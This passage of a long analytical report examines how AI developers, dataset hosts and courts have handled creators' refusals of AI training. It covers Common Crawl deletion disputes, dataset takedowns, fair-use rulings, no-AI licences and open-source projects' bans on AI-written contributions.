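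The tie may also have kept down what Google pays. A publisher that could withhold its content only by leaving search could not credibly threaten to do so, and the CMA expects the new controls to strengthen publishers' negotiating position. A threat to opt out can improve a publisher's terms even if it is never carried out, so the lack of departures does not show that the order failed. In September 2026 the trade press reported that roughly 100 publishers, invited by Google, earn money when an AI answer draws on their work, but their names are not public, and Liu could not observe any payments.

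The right to leave Google gives a publisher more bargaining power if the publisher is hard to replace. Google can easily do without one of many sites that explain how to boil an egg, so that site has little bargaining power. A news agency with exclusive reports has more, and a group of publishers that agreed to leave together would too.

Under the CMA's *Improving the way Google delivers search services in the UK* (2026), the regulator will wait 12 months to see what the first measures achieve before deciding whether to act on fair payment terms. Google must also let site owners exclude individual pages by March 2027. At present they can exclude only a domain, a subdomain or a directory. If publishers start to withhold single investigations or recipes while leaving the rest of their sites in, the lack of page-level control will partly explain the low take-up so far.

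## Removal requests and works already copied into datasets

Zyppy almost disappeared from Google's AI features within an hour of opting out, because Google chooses its sources anew for each search. But by the time an author objects to a page being used as training data, a crawler may have copied it into an archive, somebody may have filtered that archive into a training dataset, other people may have downloaded the dataset, and a company may have trained a model on it. Whoever grants the author's request usually controls only one of these copies.

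### Why a trained model does not forget

To train a language model, a program shows it passages of text and adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make each correct next word slightly more likely. What the model learns from an article is stored in the same weights as everything else it learns, so the finished model contains no file for that article that somebody could delete. Deleting the dataset does not change the weights.

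The exact remedy is to remove the article from the dataset and train again from the beginning, which costs about as much as the first run. A cheaper method is unlearning, in which developers continue training the model to try to suppress particular material, but it is hard to show that no trace remains. Another is to filter the model's output for copied passages, though this leaves the weights unchanged.

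The problem can also carry over to later models. Hutiri and colleagues point out that developers can train a second model on text or images that the first one generated, and that nobody can then trace whose work made that synthetic material possible. A removal request made after training can realistically change only the next model, and only if its developer leaves out both the work and its copies.

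### Opt-outs that AI developers offered

BigCode, an open research project led by ServiceNow and Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing AI models and datasets, came close to meeting those conditions. In 2022 it released The Stack, a large collection of source code from GitHub under permissive licences, which let others reuse the work with few restrictions. Programmers could check whether The Stack included their code and ask BigCode to have it removed. People who downloaded The Stack had to agree to move to the newest version, so that removals would reach their copies too.

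Before training its StarCoder2 models, BigCode gave programmers until 20 November 2023 to object. It then removed 1,561 repositories belonging to 91 users and organisations, a total of 22,066 files. The new version of The Stack held about three billion files, so BigCode removed fewer than one in 100,000. The requests clearly constrained BigCode, which had the files, meant to use them and dropped them when people asked. But this is weak evidence about what a developer would do if complying put it at a disadvantage. As with artists and robots.txt, the low number of requests is also little evidence of what programmers wanted.

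Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, made artists a similar offer. It had trained earlier versions on data from LAION, a German nonprofit. Spawning, a start-up founded by artists, ran a website where people could search LAION's collection and mark images to exclude from training. In December 2022 Stability promised to honour those marks when it trained Stable Diffusion 3, and by March 2023 Spawning had counted about 80 million opted-out images. The promise did not cover the earlier models, which anyone could download. Stability released Stable Diffusion 3 in 2024 without publishing its training images, so outsiders cannot check them against Spawning's list.

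LAION distributes links and captions instead of images. If an artist takes an image off the web, anyone who downloads the collection later will find a broken link, but a company that already has the image keeps its copy.

In May 2024, OpenAI announced a more ambitious tool, Media Manager, which would let creators tell the company what they owned and whether it could train on it. OpenAI said the tool would identify copyrighted text, images, audio and video across many sources, and aimed to have it in place by 2025. Unlike robots.txt, it could have helped people whose work appears on sites they do not control. In a June letter to the US Copyright Office, OpenAI (2024) wrote that it was exploring ways to exchange creators' preferences with other AI companies.

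The deadline passed without a release. PetaPixel's *OpenAI Fails to Deliver Opt-Out System for Photographers* (2025) reports that OpenAI had stopped mentioning the tool after an August 2024 update, which said development was continuing. A former employee told TechCrunch, "I don't think it was a priority", as quoted in *OpenAI Failed to Deliver Opt-out Tool* (2025). OpenAI seems to have released nothing under that name since. It announced the tool while facing lawsuits and criticism from creators, so the announcement may have been useful to the company even without a product. On the cheap-talk view, this is the kind of promise to expect. But OpenAI may also have underestimated how hard it is to recognise every copy of a work across the web.

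### Datasets that people took down

Books3 is the best-known dataset to be taken down after a complaint. A programmer compiled it in 2020 from the text of nearly 200,000 books, mostly copyrighted, and it spread as part of a larger public training collection. Meta used it to train the first version of its Llama model. In August 2023 the website hosting the file removed it after the Danish Rights Alliance, a copyright group, demanded it. People who had already downloaded the books kept them, and Meta had released Llama six months earlier. Authors were still suing companies over Books3 in 2024 and 2025.

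A Dutch case went further because the copyright group pursued the model as well as the data. *Copyright group takes down Dutch language AI dataset* (Sterling, 2024) reported that in August 2024 a person who had offered a large Dutch dataset for download agreed to a cease-and-desist order from BREIN, the Dutch counterpart of the Danish group. The developer of GEITje-7B, a Dutch language model, had apparently used the same dataset. According to BREIN's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), it held tens of thousands of illegally copied books, millions of lines from news sites, and subtitles from illegal sources. GEITje-7B stayed online for about five months after the dataset was removed, until BREIN had the model taken down in January 2025. A second Dutch model went offline soon afterwards.

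These are rare cases of developers withdrawing a model over its training data. Both were small models built on Mistral-7B, a free model from the French company Mistral. BREIN has obtained more than a hundred court judgments, so the developers had good reason to expect a lawsuit. Withdrawing a model stops new downloads but does not remove copies people already have.

Two online communities have gotten datasets withdrawn from Hugging Face by protesting. In November 2024 a Hugging Face employee posted a dataset of one million public posts from the social network Bluesky, then deleted it within about a day after angry replies from users. Other people then published larger collections, including one of almost 300 million posts, according to the technology news site 404 Media. In April 2025 members of Archive of Our Own, a fan fiction site, found that someone had uploaded about 12.6 million of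 its stories. The nonprofit that runs the archive sent Hugging Face a copyright notice, and Hugging Face disabled access. The uploader contested the notice.

| Material | Who received the request | What they did | What stayed in circulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code in The Stack | BigCode | Removed it before training StarCoder2 | Older downloads, if users did not update |
| Images marked through Spawning | Stability AI | Promised to leave them out of Stable Diffusion 3 | Earlier Stable Diffusion models |
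| Books3 | The website hosting it | Took it down in August 2023 | Downloaded copies, and models such as Llama |
| Dutch text collection | The person distributing it | Took it down in August 2024 | GEITje-7B, for five more months |
| GEITje-7B | Its maker, under pressure from BREIN | Withdrew it in January 2025 | Downloaded copies of the model |
| Bluesky posts | The employee who posted them | Deleted them within about a day | Larger collections by other people |
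| Fan fiction | Hugging Face | Disabled access in 2025 | Any copies made before then |

BigCode treated its objectors best because it ran both the dataset and the training, and asked before it trained. In the takedowns, the person or company that received the request had no control over the models. The Bluesky case suggests that protest can prompt new copies, since the larger collections appeared after the publicity. All of these requests still had some use, because a dataset missing from its usual place is harder to use openly, and a company that trains on it after a public takedown will find it harder to claim ignorance.

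### What Common Crawl does with a removal request

The largest collection that publishers want their work removed from is Common Crawl's archive, which dates back to 2008. It made up 60% of the training mix for OpenAI's GPT-3, according to the *New York Times* lawsuit complaint cited by Tobitt (2026) in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*. Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, obeys only the robots.txt in place at each visit, so a newspaper that blocked it in 2023 kept later articles out of the archive but left fifteen years of earlier ones in.

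Publishers began asking for deletion, and Tobitt reports that Common Crawl agreed to remove *New York Times* articles and confirmed a separate request from the Danish Rights Alliance. On 4 November 2025 *The Atlantic* published an investigation by Alex Reisner, who found that material from both was still available. According to PPC Land, Reisner also reported that the archive had supplied AI companies with millions of paywalled articles. *The Atlantic* accused Common Crawl of apparently lying to publishers.

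Common Crawl's executive director, Rich Skrenta, denied it the same day in *Setting the Record Straight* (Skrenta, 2025), writing that Common Crawl does not go behind paywalls and that nobody there had claimed removal was instantaneous or complete. According to the reply, Common Crawl stores pages in large files that it does not edit after publication. When a publisher asks for deletion, Common Crawl leaves the publisher's addresses out of later crawls and makes them inaccessible through its public search tools and indices.

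An index tells a user which file holds a given page. If an entry is missing, someone looking for a single article won't find it, but a developer building a training set usually downloads whole files and processes everything in them, so the missing entry makes no difference. A publisher who searches for its own site will see "no captures" and may reasonably conclude that its articles are gone. Skrenta says such a result "does not mean deception" because it reflects how Common Crawl generates indices, not what it stores. That is a fair description of the software, but Common Crawl could have told publishers this when they asked.

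The claim that the files cannot change rests more on policy and cost than on technical limits. Anyone can write a new version of a file without certain pages, although the archive then no longer matches what earlier research used. *Unauthorized Use of Content for AI Purposes* (2026), a letter from the News/Media Alliance to Skrenta, points out that Common Crawl's own terms reserve the right to remove any content at any time. According to a letter from lawyers for Digital Content Next, another American publishers' association, Common Crawl sometimes confirmed that it was complying and later said that the cost of solving technical problems had prevented it from doing so.

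BREIN seems to have had the best result. Acting for several Dutch news publishers, it announced, also on 4 November 2025, that Common Crawl was removing more than two million of their articles, according to Piracy Monitor's *Netherlands*. In its annual report, however, BREIN writes that Common Crawl made the articles "inaccessible", the same word Skrenta uses for hiding pages from the public tools. BREIN's publications do not make clear whether the articles were also removed from the files that developers download. BREIN adds that Common Crawl said it would respect robots.txt from then on, whereas Skrenta says it had already done so for over a decade.

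Since September 2025, Common Crawl (2025) has also kept a public registry of every legal opt-out request it receives, so that developers who use its data know which publishers have objected. This could help because those developers never load the publishers' robots.txt files, but the registry only provides information. The News/Media Alliance complains that it is listed among 27 headings at the bottom of the home page and includes no instruction to exclude the listed sites. The association also notes that Common Crawl anticipates AI training in its terms, which require users to protect it against legal claims arising from that training.

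The association sent its letter on 29 April 2026, and wrote that some members were still waiting on removal requests more than two and a half years old. It demanded, among other things, prompt deletion on request and a ban on using the archive for AI without permission. Bloomberg's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026) reported that 20 publishers backed the letter, including CNN, NBC and USA Today. By June the registry listed more than 900 news sites under the association's entry, which was easier to do than meeting its other demands.

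That month Digital Content Next sent its own cease-and-desist letter, and Skrenta declined to comment on it. The association's lawyers are considering whether Common Crawl's assurances to publishers amounted to misrepresentation. The one court that enforced Do Not Track also ruled on a company's own promise, so a misrepresentation claim may have a better chance than a claim that an opt-out is binding by itself.

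Publishers who asked for deletion have therefore got a place on a list, absence from the search tools, and exclusion from future crawls. They could have excluded themselves from future crawls by adding two lines to robots.txt. Common Crawl's incentives may contribute to the delay in deleting their pages. The News/Media Alliance calculates from tax filings that over 60% of the money donated to Common Crawl in 2024 came from donors tied to AI companies or data brokers, including Anthropic and OpenAI. Skrenta says such donations cover a small fraction of Common Crawl's needs and give donors no say over what it removes. These claims are hard to reconcile unless Common Crawl funded most of its spending that year from something other than new donations. Deleting pages from petabytes of files would also be expensive for a small organisation, so the delay can be explained without the donations.

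### What the refused pages are worth

A developer can honour late refusals without waiting for Common Crawl by checking each site's current robots.txt and dropping the pages of any site that now objects, however old the copy. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of doing this in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* They started from FineWeb-Edu, a dataset of educational pages selected from Common Crawl, and removed the sites that by January 2025 refused the AI crawlers on the researchers' list. The filtered dataset had 8% fewer tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads.

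They then trained one model on each version, each with 1.5 billion weights and 100 billion tokens of text, and gave both the same ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning. They call the difference in performance the data compliance gap. The model trained on everything averaged 42.5%, and the one trained without the refused pages averaged 42.8%. A third model, trained after the researchers also removed 1,158 news publishers (about another 4% of the text), did about as well as the other two.

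Three of the ten tests show why these averages deserve some caution:

| Test | Score from guessing | All pages | Refusing sites removed | All listed news removed too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (school and professional subjects) | 25% | 32.0% | 32.0% | 31.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 20% | 20.8% | 20.2% | 20.6% |
| Winogrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 50% | 52.2% | 57.5% | 55.2% |

On CommonsenseQA, all three models scored barely better than chance, so losing data could not lower their scores much. The filtered model's whole lead comes from Winogrande. Without that test, the averages are 41.4% for the full dataset and 41.1% for the filtered one. That difference is still tiny, so the main finding holds for models of this size.

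The loss was easier to see on narrower questions. Models trained without the refused pages did worse on facts from tables and lists, and on statements altered to mislead them. The researchers also took a filtered model already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens and trained it on another 100 billion, with or without refused pages from medical sites. Adding those pages raised its score on PubMedQA, a test built from biomedical research, from 61.4% to 63.0%, and on a set of public health and science questions from 44.5% to 46.9%. Some other scores moved by about a point for no apparent reason, so the second gain is more convincing than the first. Adding refused news pages did not help on questions drawn from Reuters articles.

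One reason removing the news made so little difference is that much of it remained in the filtered dataset. The researchers searched both datasets for documents that shared a run of 50 words with pages from nytimes.com. These made up 0.354% of the full dataset and 0.267% of the filtered one, so removing the newspaper's site and the other refusing sites cut the share by only about a quarter. In the remaining cases they inspected, other sites had often republished the text. The developer in the invented example, who recovers two thirds of the refused pages from archives, would not need an archive with a dataset of this kind, because it already contains the copies.

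The same copies limit how much removal helps the newspaper. When prompted with the openings of *New York Times* articles, the model trained without sites that opted out reproduced slightly shorter passages than the model trained on everything. The average longest match fell about 8%, from 23.1 to 21.3 on the researchers' measure. Some of the remaining overlap is ordinary phrasing that any model would match by chance. The filtered model was also slightly less accurate on factual questions about the articles, answering 27.5% correctly compared with 28.9%.

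### The price of obeying

These results give little support to developers who say that honouring opt-outs would hurt their models' performance too much, at least for general knowledge. Fan and colleagues recommend honouring them. Switzerland's national AI programme, which funded the work, has since done so on a larger scale. Its Apertus models, released in September 2025 with up to 70 billion weights, were trained without pages from sites that had added opt-outs after the crawl.

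But the experiment probably understates how much obeying refusals would hurt the biggest companies' models. Both models in the experiment were trained on 100 billion tokens, with other pages replacing the refused ones in the filtered dataset, so the result measures only whether the refused pages are better than their replacements. A company that already uses all the good text it can find would have no replacements, so it would also have less training data. The comparison also starts from Common Crawl, which had already skipped sites that blocked CCBot at the time. The "full" dataset was therefore missing pages from some of the sites that refused earliest and most firmly, and the gap does not include the effect of losing them.

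Losing a rare page may also hurt larger models more if they retain more from each page. In the same paper, larger models in one family reproduced longer passages of the newspaper, with lengths rising from 19.5 for the smallest model to 31.0 for the largest. The researchers leave open how the gap changes with size.

When excluding publishers' text barely affects a model's performance, developers are more likely to honor opt-outs, but publishers have less bargaining power. A newspaper gains little leverage by threatening to withhold its archive from training, because on these tests a model can do without it even if more than a thousand other news publishers also withhold theirs. Medical publishers have more leverage because their text seems harder to replace.

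Many people who ask for removal are not bargaining with the developer. A fan-fiction writer who wants her stories out of a dataset gains nothing from the finding that the model would be just as good without them, but the finding does remove the developer's best excuse for keeping them.

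## Licences and terms that forbid AI training

A developer that turns down the fan-fiction writer might say it never needed her permission, and the legal force of a no-AI licence depends largely on whether that is true.

Copyright reserves certain acts to the author, such as copying a work and distributing the copies. A licence lets other people do some of these things if they keep to its conditions. The case against no-AI licences, which can be called the permission argument, starts from the fact that a licence condition binds only someone who needs the permission. If the law already allows a developer to train on a work, the developer can ignore a condition that forbids it. Similarly, US law lets a book reviewer quote a few lines, so a licence that said "no quotation in reviews" would not stop her.

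Some of the most widely used public licences reflect this reasoning. The nonprofit Creative Commons (CC) writes standard licences for sharing creative work, which state that their terms do not apply where a copyright exception covers the use. The GNU General Public License (GPL), a common software licence, acknowledges fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent.

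The argument can still fail in three ways. Training might not be fair use. The developer might have agreed not to train, and courts can enforce that agreement under contract law even if copyright law allows the training. Obtaining the copy used for training may also be unlawful, even if the training is not.

### What US courts have decided about training

American judges decide whether copying is fair use by weighing its purpose, the kind of work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the original. They treat a "transformative" use, one with a new purpose, more favourably.

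In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, as was buying and scanning printed books. He analysed the company's central library of pirated books separately, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* notes, and did not excuse it. Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK* reports that a judge gave final approval to the company's $1.5 billion settlement in July 2026. On Alsup's reasoning, a company that had bought and scanned the same books would have owed the authors nothing beyond the purchase price. The settlement therefore gives developers a strong reason to pay for their copies but hardly any reason to heed a no-AI notice inside them.

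Two days after Alsup's decision, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a suit by thirteen authors. According to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026), he found the training highly transformative, so the authors needed decisive evidence of market harm, and they had none. Chhabria suggested that other authors might win by showing that AI-written books crowd theirs out of the market. In June 2026 the thirteen asked him for permission to appeal, Law360 reported in *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*.

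Both judges also refused to count as market harm the fees that authors could have charged for training. If lost fees counted, almost no use could be fair, because an owner can always say that it would have sold permission. On this view, offering a training licence for sale does not make unlicensed training unlawful. But in a 1994 case about journal articles that Texaco's scientists had photocopied, a New York appeals court did count lost fees, because publishers already had a workable system for selling such permissions.

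The older Texaco ruling binds Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan, who is hearing the largest pending case, the combined suits of the *New York Times*, the Authors Guild and others against OpenAI and Microsoft. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the parties asked him in September 2026 to decide the fair-use question without a trial, and that on 6 November he approved the filing of 56 outside briefs. The publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI quotes 20 supportive briefs, one of them from the US government. If Stein follows the Texaco reasoning, a working market in training licences could count against OpenAI.

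The only appeals court to have ruled on AI training and fair use rejected the fair use defence. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, had trained a legal search engine on material derived from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit held that Ross had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes, the short summaries that Westlaw's editors write for court opinions. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the training step did not help Ross because Westlaw uses headnotes to help people find relevant law, and Ross used them to build a tool for the same purpose and customers. Ross could have written its training questions from the roughly ten million free court opinions it already had, and the court wrote that "ease is not a justification for copying."

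Ross's system wrote no text of its own, so the ruling does not settle the matter for chatbots. Still, the court's point about ease could trouble developers who rely on pages whose owners opted out. Fan and colleagues found that a model does about as well on general knowledge without those pages, which makes it harder to argue that copying them was necessary. The Third Circuit gave weight to necessity partly because it saw no new purpose in Ross's use, so a court that finds training transformative might not consider it.

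The music publishers' suit against Anthropic may bring the next ruling. Anthropic argues that training Claude on song lyrics is fair use and that users cause any lyrics in its output, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026). Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that the judge called the fair-use arguments "slippery" at a hearing in late October 2026.

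Williams (2026), in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, calls it unsettled whether developers need permission to train on copyrighted text, and that seems right. The argument that they don't is strongest for a general-purpose model trained on lawfully acquired text, and weakest for a product that replaces its source. It is also weaker in the European Union, where a valid reservation of rights removes the general permission for text and data mining.

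### Terms of service

A website's terms of service can forbid scraping or AI training. People can promise not to do things that the law allows, so a developer that accepted such terms could be liable for breach of contract even if its training is fair use. Website owners have had trouble showing that the scraper agreed to the terms and that federal copyright law does not preempt the contract claim.

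A website can most easily prove that a scraper agreed to its terms when the scraper has an account. In 2022 a federal judge found that hiQ, a data company that scraped LinkedIn profiles, had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, which hiQ had accepted as a customer. The case ended in a $500,000 judgment against hiQ. But when Meta sued the data seller Bright Data, the same judge held in January 2024 that Meta's terms did not cover scraping public pages while logged out.

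The second difficulty is that the US Copyright Act overrides state-law claims that amount to copyright claims under another name. Genius, a website that publishes song lyrics, accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms. Genius did not own the songs, and in 2022 the appeals court in New York threw out its contract claim because the Copyright Act overrode it. In 2024 Alsup dismissed X's original complaint against Bright Data for similar reasons, since most of the posts belonged to X's users. In 1996, however, an appeals court in Chicago enforced a licence, packaged with a telephone directory on disc, that limited buyers to non-commercial use. A publisher's chances may therefore depend on where it sues.

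A training crawler typically visits public pages without having an account or clicking "I agree". That would explain why Cui and colleagues found so many pages in FineWeb from sites whose policies forbid AI training. Their finding doesn't show that any developer considered the terms and decided to break them.

Terms can also matter without a contract claim, because a developer that knowingly evades a refusal may weaken its fair use defence. Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model* recounts that Thomson Reuters refused Ross a licence, and that Ross then got its training material through a contractor, LegalEase. According to Brinsa, the court also noted that Ross had tried to enter Westlaw with an investor's login after hearing that this broke Westlaw's terms. The court said that such conduct counted against Ross, to whatever extent good faith still matters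 in fair use.

### The GitHub Copilot case

Programmers have tried to enforce open-source licences against Copilot, a coding assistant from GitHub, which Microsoft owns. Most such licences let anyone copy the code, and many require copies to keep the author's name and the licence text. The programmers allege that Copilot, whose underlying model was trained on public GitHub repositories, sometimes reproduces their code almost word for word without the name and licence text.

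Programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI in November 2022, mainly under a section of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act that forbids removing copyright notices. On 16 September 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled against them on this claim. Miller (2026), writing for the court in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, held that Copilot does not remove a notice from an existing copy of the code, but generates a new work that never had one. The programmers also argued that the law was broken when their code went into training, but the court declined to consider this because they had forfeited the argument. Whether stripping notices from training data breaks this law therefore remains an open question in the Ninth Circuit.

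*US District Court Decision in AI's Favor Worries Open-Source Developers* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) describes unease among the people whose licences are at stake. In *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, Mullin (2026) welcomed the ruling, arguing that the programmers' theory would have stretched a narrow rule into a new kind of copyright liability. Mullin was writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that filed a brief in the case.

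Two breach-of-contract claims remain in the complaint, and they bear more directly on the permission argument. Fair use is a defence to copyright infringement but not to breach of contract, so the programmers could win even if training is fair use, provided they can show that the companies accepted the licences. The companies can reply that they never accepted them, or that GitHub's own terms already gave it the permissions it needed.

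GitHub did bring Copilot closer to the licences' terms. In November 2022, days before the suit, it announced a feature that would show users when a suggestion matched public code and which licence applied. Programmers had been complaining for more than a year, but a lawyer for the eventual plaintiffs had publicly announced an investigation two weeks earlier. The timing fits fear of a lawsuit at least as well as respect for the licences.

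### What different terms ask for

Authors and publishers use several other kinds of terms, such as licence files in code repositories and notices in books. AI companies' published promises about robots.txt do not cover most of these terms, because they are not rules for crawlers.

| Kind of term | What it asks | Public commitment by a large AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| No-AI software licence | Do not train on this code | None known |
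| Non-commercial licence, such as CC BY-NC | No mainly commercial use, which might include training a paid model | None known |
| Share-alike licence, such as CC BY-SA or the GPL | Release adaptations on the same terms, which might include a model | None known |
| Terms of service | Often, no automated collection or AI training | None known |
| Notice on a book's copyright page | Do not train on this book | None known |
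| Really Simple Licensing | Use the site only on published terms, which may include payment | None among the launch partners |
| CC signals | Follow the owner's stated preferences about AI use | Still in development in September 2026 |
| Behavioural-use licence on a model | Do not use the model for listed purposes | AI developers write these themselves |

The Auditable Commercial License (2026) is a no-AI licence for software whose source code customers may read. It forbids using the code as training data, with an exception for ordinary AI tools, and requires customers to impose the same ban on their AI vendors. This partly avoids the permission argument, because a company that installs the software does need permission to copy it. A developer that finds the source code on a public website is harder to hold to the ban. The ban on each version also expires after four years, when the version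 switches to Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no rule against training.

Programmers who want their software to stay open source cannot simply add a similar clause. The usual definition of open source rules out bans on particular fields of use, and version 3 of the GPL lets recipients remove extra restrictions that an author adds.

Notices in books have the least legal support in the US. Penguin Random House, the largest English-language trade publisher, added a ban on AI training to its copyright pages in 2024. In 1908 the US Supreme Court refused to enforce a notice in a novel that forbade shops to sell it for less than a dollar, because the publisher had no contract with Macy's, which had sold it for 89 cents. Online notices work no better in practice. Hutiri and colleagues cite research that found hundreds of millions of items with copyright or do-not-scrape notices in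 CommonPool, a public dataset of images and captions. This is evidence that automated collection takes in material despite such notices, but not that the dataset's makers would have ignored a signal their software could read.

Really Simple Licensing (RSL), launched in September 2025, aims to make licence terms readable by software. A site owner adds a line to robots.txt that points to a licence, which can set a price. Yahoo and Medium were among its first backers. If a developer does not legally need permission, a price binds it no more than a ban does, so RSL's effect will depend on whether site owners can block crawlers that do not pay. RSL could also help publishers in a court that follows the Texaco ruling, as evidence of a working licensing market.

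Creative Commons has conceded more than most licence writers, acknowledging in *Guidance on Using CC Licenses in an AI Ecosystem* (Harris, 2026) that licensing alone cannot meet all the challenges AI poses to sharing. Its response, CC signals, will let people state when and how AI may use their work. The organisation still advises people to share under open licences.

AI developers use behavioural-use licences to restrict what people do with their models, forbidding uses such as surveillance or disinformation. These licences meet the same objection, since it is unclear whether copyright protects a model's weights at all. AI companies also rely on contract terms. OpenAI forbids customers to build competing models from its output, and in January 2025 it said it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had done so. A company can consistently hold that anyone may train on public pages and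 that account holders must follow the terms they agreed to, although many authors will find this galling.

### How licence terms get lost

Even a developer that wants to respect licences often cannot tell what they are. In *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), Longpre, Mahari and colleagues traced the licences of more than 1,800 text datasets. They found that on popular hosting sites, more than 70% of licences were missing and error rates exceeded 50%.

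Licence terms also get lost when people build on one another's work. Jewitt and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced licences across 364,000 datasets, 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects. In 35.5% of the cases where a project used a model, the project's makers dropped restrictive terms by releasing the project under a permissive licence. If people dropped terms at the same rate when they turned datasets into models, only about 42% of restrictions would remain after both steps (0.645 × 0.645).

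Most of this looks like carelessness. A volunteer who uploads a dataset may leave the licence field blank, and the next person may assume that there are no restrictions. The effect on the author is the same as if someone had knowingly ignored a refusal, but the remedy is different, because reputation and staff norms can only restrain people who know that a restriction exists.

### Training only on openly licensed text

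Some developers accept licence limits. BigCode filtered The Stack, a code dataset, by licence. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) assembled *The Common Pile v0.1*, eight terabytes of openly licensed and public-domain text from 30 sources, including research papers, code and government documents. They left out works under non-commercial licences.

The Common Pile v0.1 describes two models with seven billion weights each, trained on one and two trillion tokens of public domain and openly licensed text. They performed about as well as Meta's first two Llama models of the same size, from 2023, which used unlicensed text and similar amounts of computing power. A developer can therefore train a competent small model without work whose owners have refused permission. Some doubt about the sources remains, since a website can attach an open licence to text that it does not own.

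The open-licence rule is far stricter than obeying opt-outs. Under robots.txt, crawlers may take any page the site hasn't disallowed, but under copyright, the author of a page with no licence keeps all rights to it. A developer that insists on open licences must therefore leave out most of the web. At about four characters to a token, eight terabytes of text is roughly two trillion tokens before cleaning, whereas Meta used more than 15 trillion to train Llama 3 in 2024. If courts ruled that training needs permission, the largest developers would have to buy licences for much of that difference or do without it, and it is far more than Fan and colleagues' 8% of tokens.

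## Bans on AI-generated contributions

Open-source programmers have little legal power over who trains on their code, but they decide what goes into their own projects. An outsider who wants to change a project submits a proposed set of edits, called a pull request, which the maintainers accept or reject. Some projects now reject any pull request written with AI.

If someone uses Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write a patch for a project that bans AI, the maintainers can reject the patch and block the contributor, but they have no dealings with Anthropic. The ban affects Anthropic only if Claude Code declines the work or warns the user. A robots.txt file, by contrast, gives instructions to a crawler that the AI company runs.

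### The rules and the reasons for them

Bans are less common than the attention they get suggests. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, checked the 2,000 most popular projects on GitHub, the largest host of open-source code, and 36 other well-known projects and organisations. They found 281 AI policies, of which 42 (14.9%) forbid AI-written code. Those 42 bans cover about 2% of the projects and organisations checked. Another 83.3% of the policies allow or encourage AI-written code, usually with conditions. Nearly half of the policies (48.8%) require contributors to disclose AI use, and two thirds require a person to understand, review or test the work.

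| Project | Date | Rule | Main stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentoo, a version of Linux | April 2024 | No content made with the help of AI language tools | Copyright, quality and ethics |
| NetBSD, an operating system | Spring 2024 | AI code is "presumed to be tainted" and needs written approval first | Doubtful origin |
| QEMU, which imitates computer hardware in software | 2025 | No contribution believed to contain or derive from AI output | Contributors cannot certify where the code came from |
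| Linux kernel | In place by 2026 | AI allowed, but contributors credit it | To track AI's role in kernel development |
| Rust's main code repository | August 2026 | Rules for AI-written code, issues and comments | Reviewers' time, and polish that no longer shows understanding |

The programming language Zig has one of the broadest bans, which covers prose as well as code. By contrast, codenote's *How OSS Contribution Policies Changed in Response to AI Slop* places LLVM, a collection of compiler software, and the Linux kernel among projects that accept AI-assisted work if a person stays in charge of it.

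The copyright argument is clearest in QEMU's *code provenance*. QEMU contributors must certify that they have the right to submit their code. AI models are trained on code under many licences, some of them incompatible with QEMU's, and the legal status of their output is unsettled, so a contributor who submits AI output cannot honestly sign the certificate. Gentoo's *AI policy* (2024) also puts copyright first, and Tom's Hardware's *Linux distros ban 'tainted' AI-generated code* quotes wording from NetBSD that treats AI code as suspect whatever its quality.

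RedMonk, an analyst firm, found that most policies give more weight to quality and the burden on reviewers than to copyright. Nelson (2026) explains in *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy* why that burden grew. A polished patch used to suggest that its author had put in effort and understood the problem, so reviewers could trust it a little before reading it. With AI, people can produce polished patches much faster and without that effort or understanding.

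### Whether contributors obey

Nobody seems to have compared a project's pull requests before and after a ban, which would be the natural test of whether it constrained contributors. The best available evidence comes from maintainers. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) reports that a search of 10,000 popular projects found 1,786 pull requests, in 76 projects, that maintainers had marked as "AI slop", meaning low-value machine-made work. The monthly count rose from a handful in early 2025 to more than 300 in each of May, June and July 2026.

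Maintainers cited a breach of the project's AI policy in 141 cases. Only 13.9% of contributors disclosed at the start that they had used AI, and another 1.6% did so after a maintainer asked. These figures don't measure the rate of compliance, because many projects do not require disclosure, maintainers seldom label good work by honest contributors as slop, and people who read a ban and stayed away do not appear in the data.

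Still, some projects with strict rules received many unwanted pull requests. Click, a Python library whose maintainers have closed pull requests under a rule against all generative AI, received 291 of the flagged pull requests from 256 people, though some may have arrived before the rule. Across the whole dataset, the typical author had opened one flagged pull request. Blocking offenders, the second most common countermeasure in Hora and colleagues' count, therefore mostly affects people who would not have submitted another.

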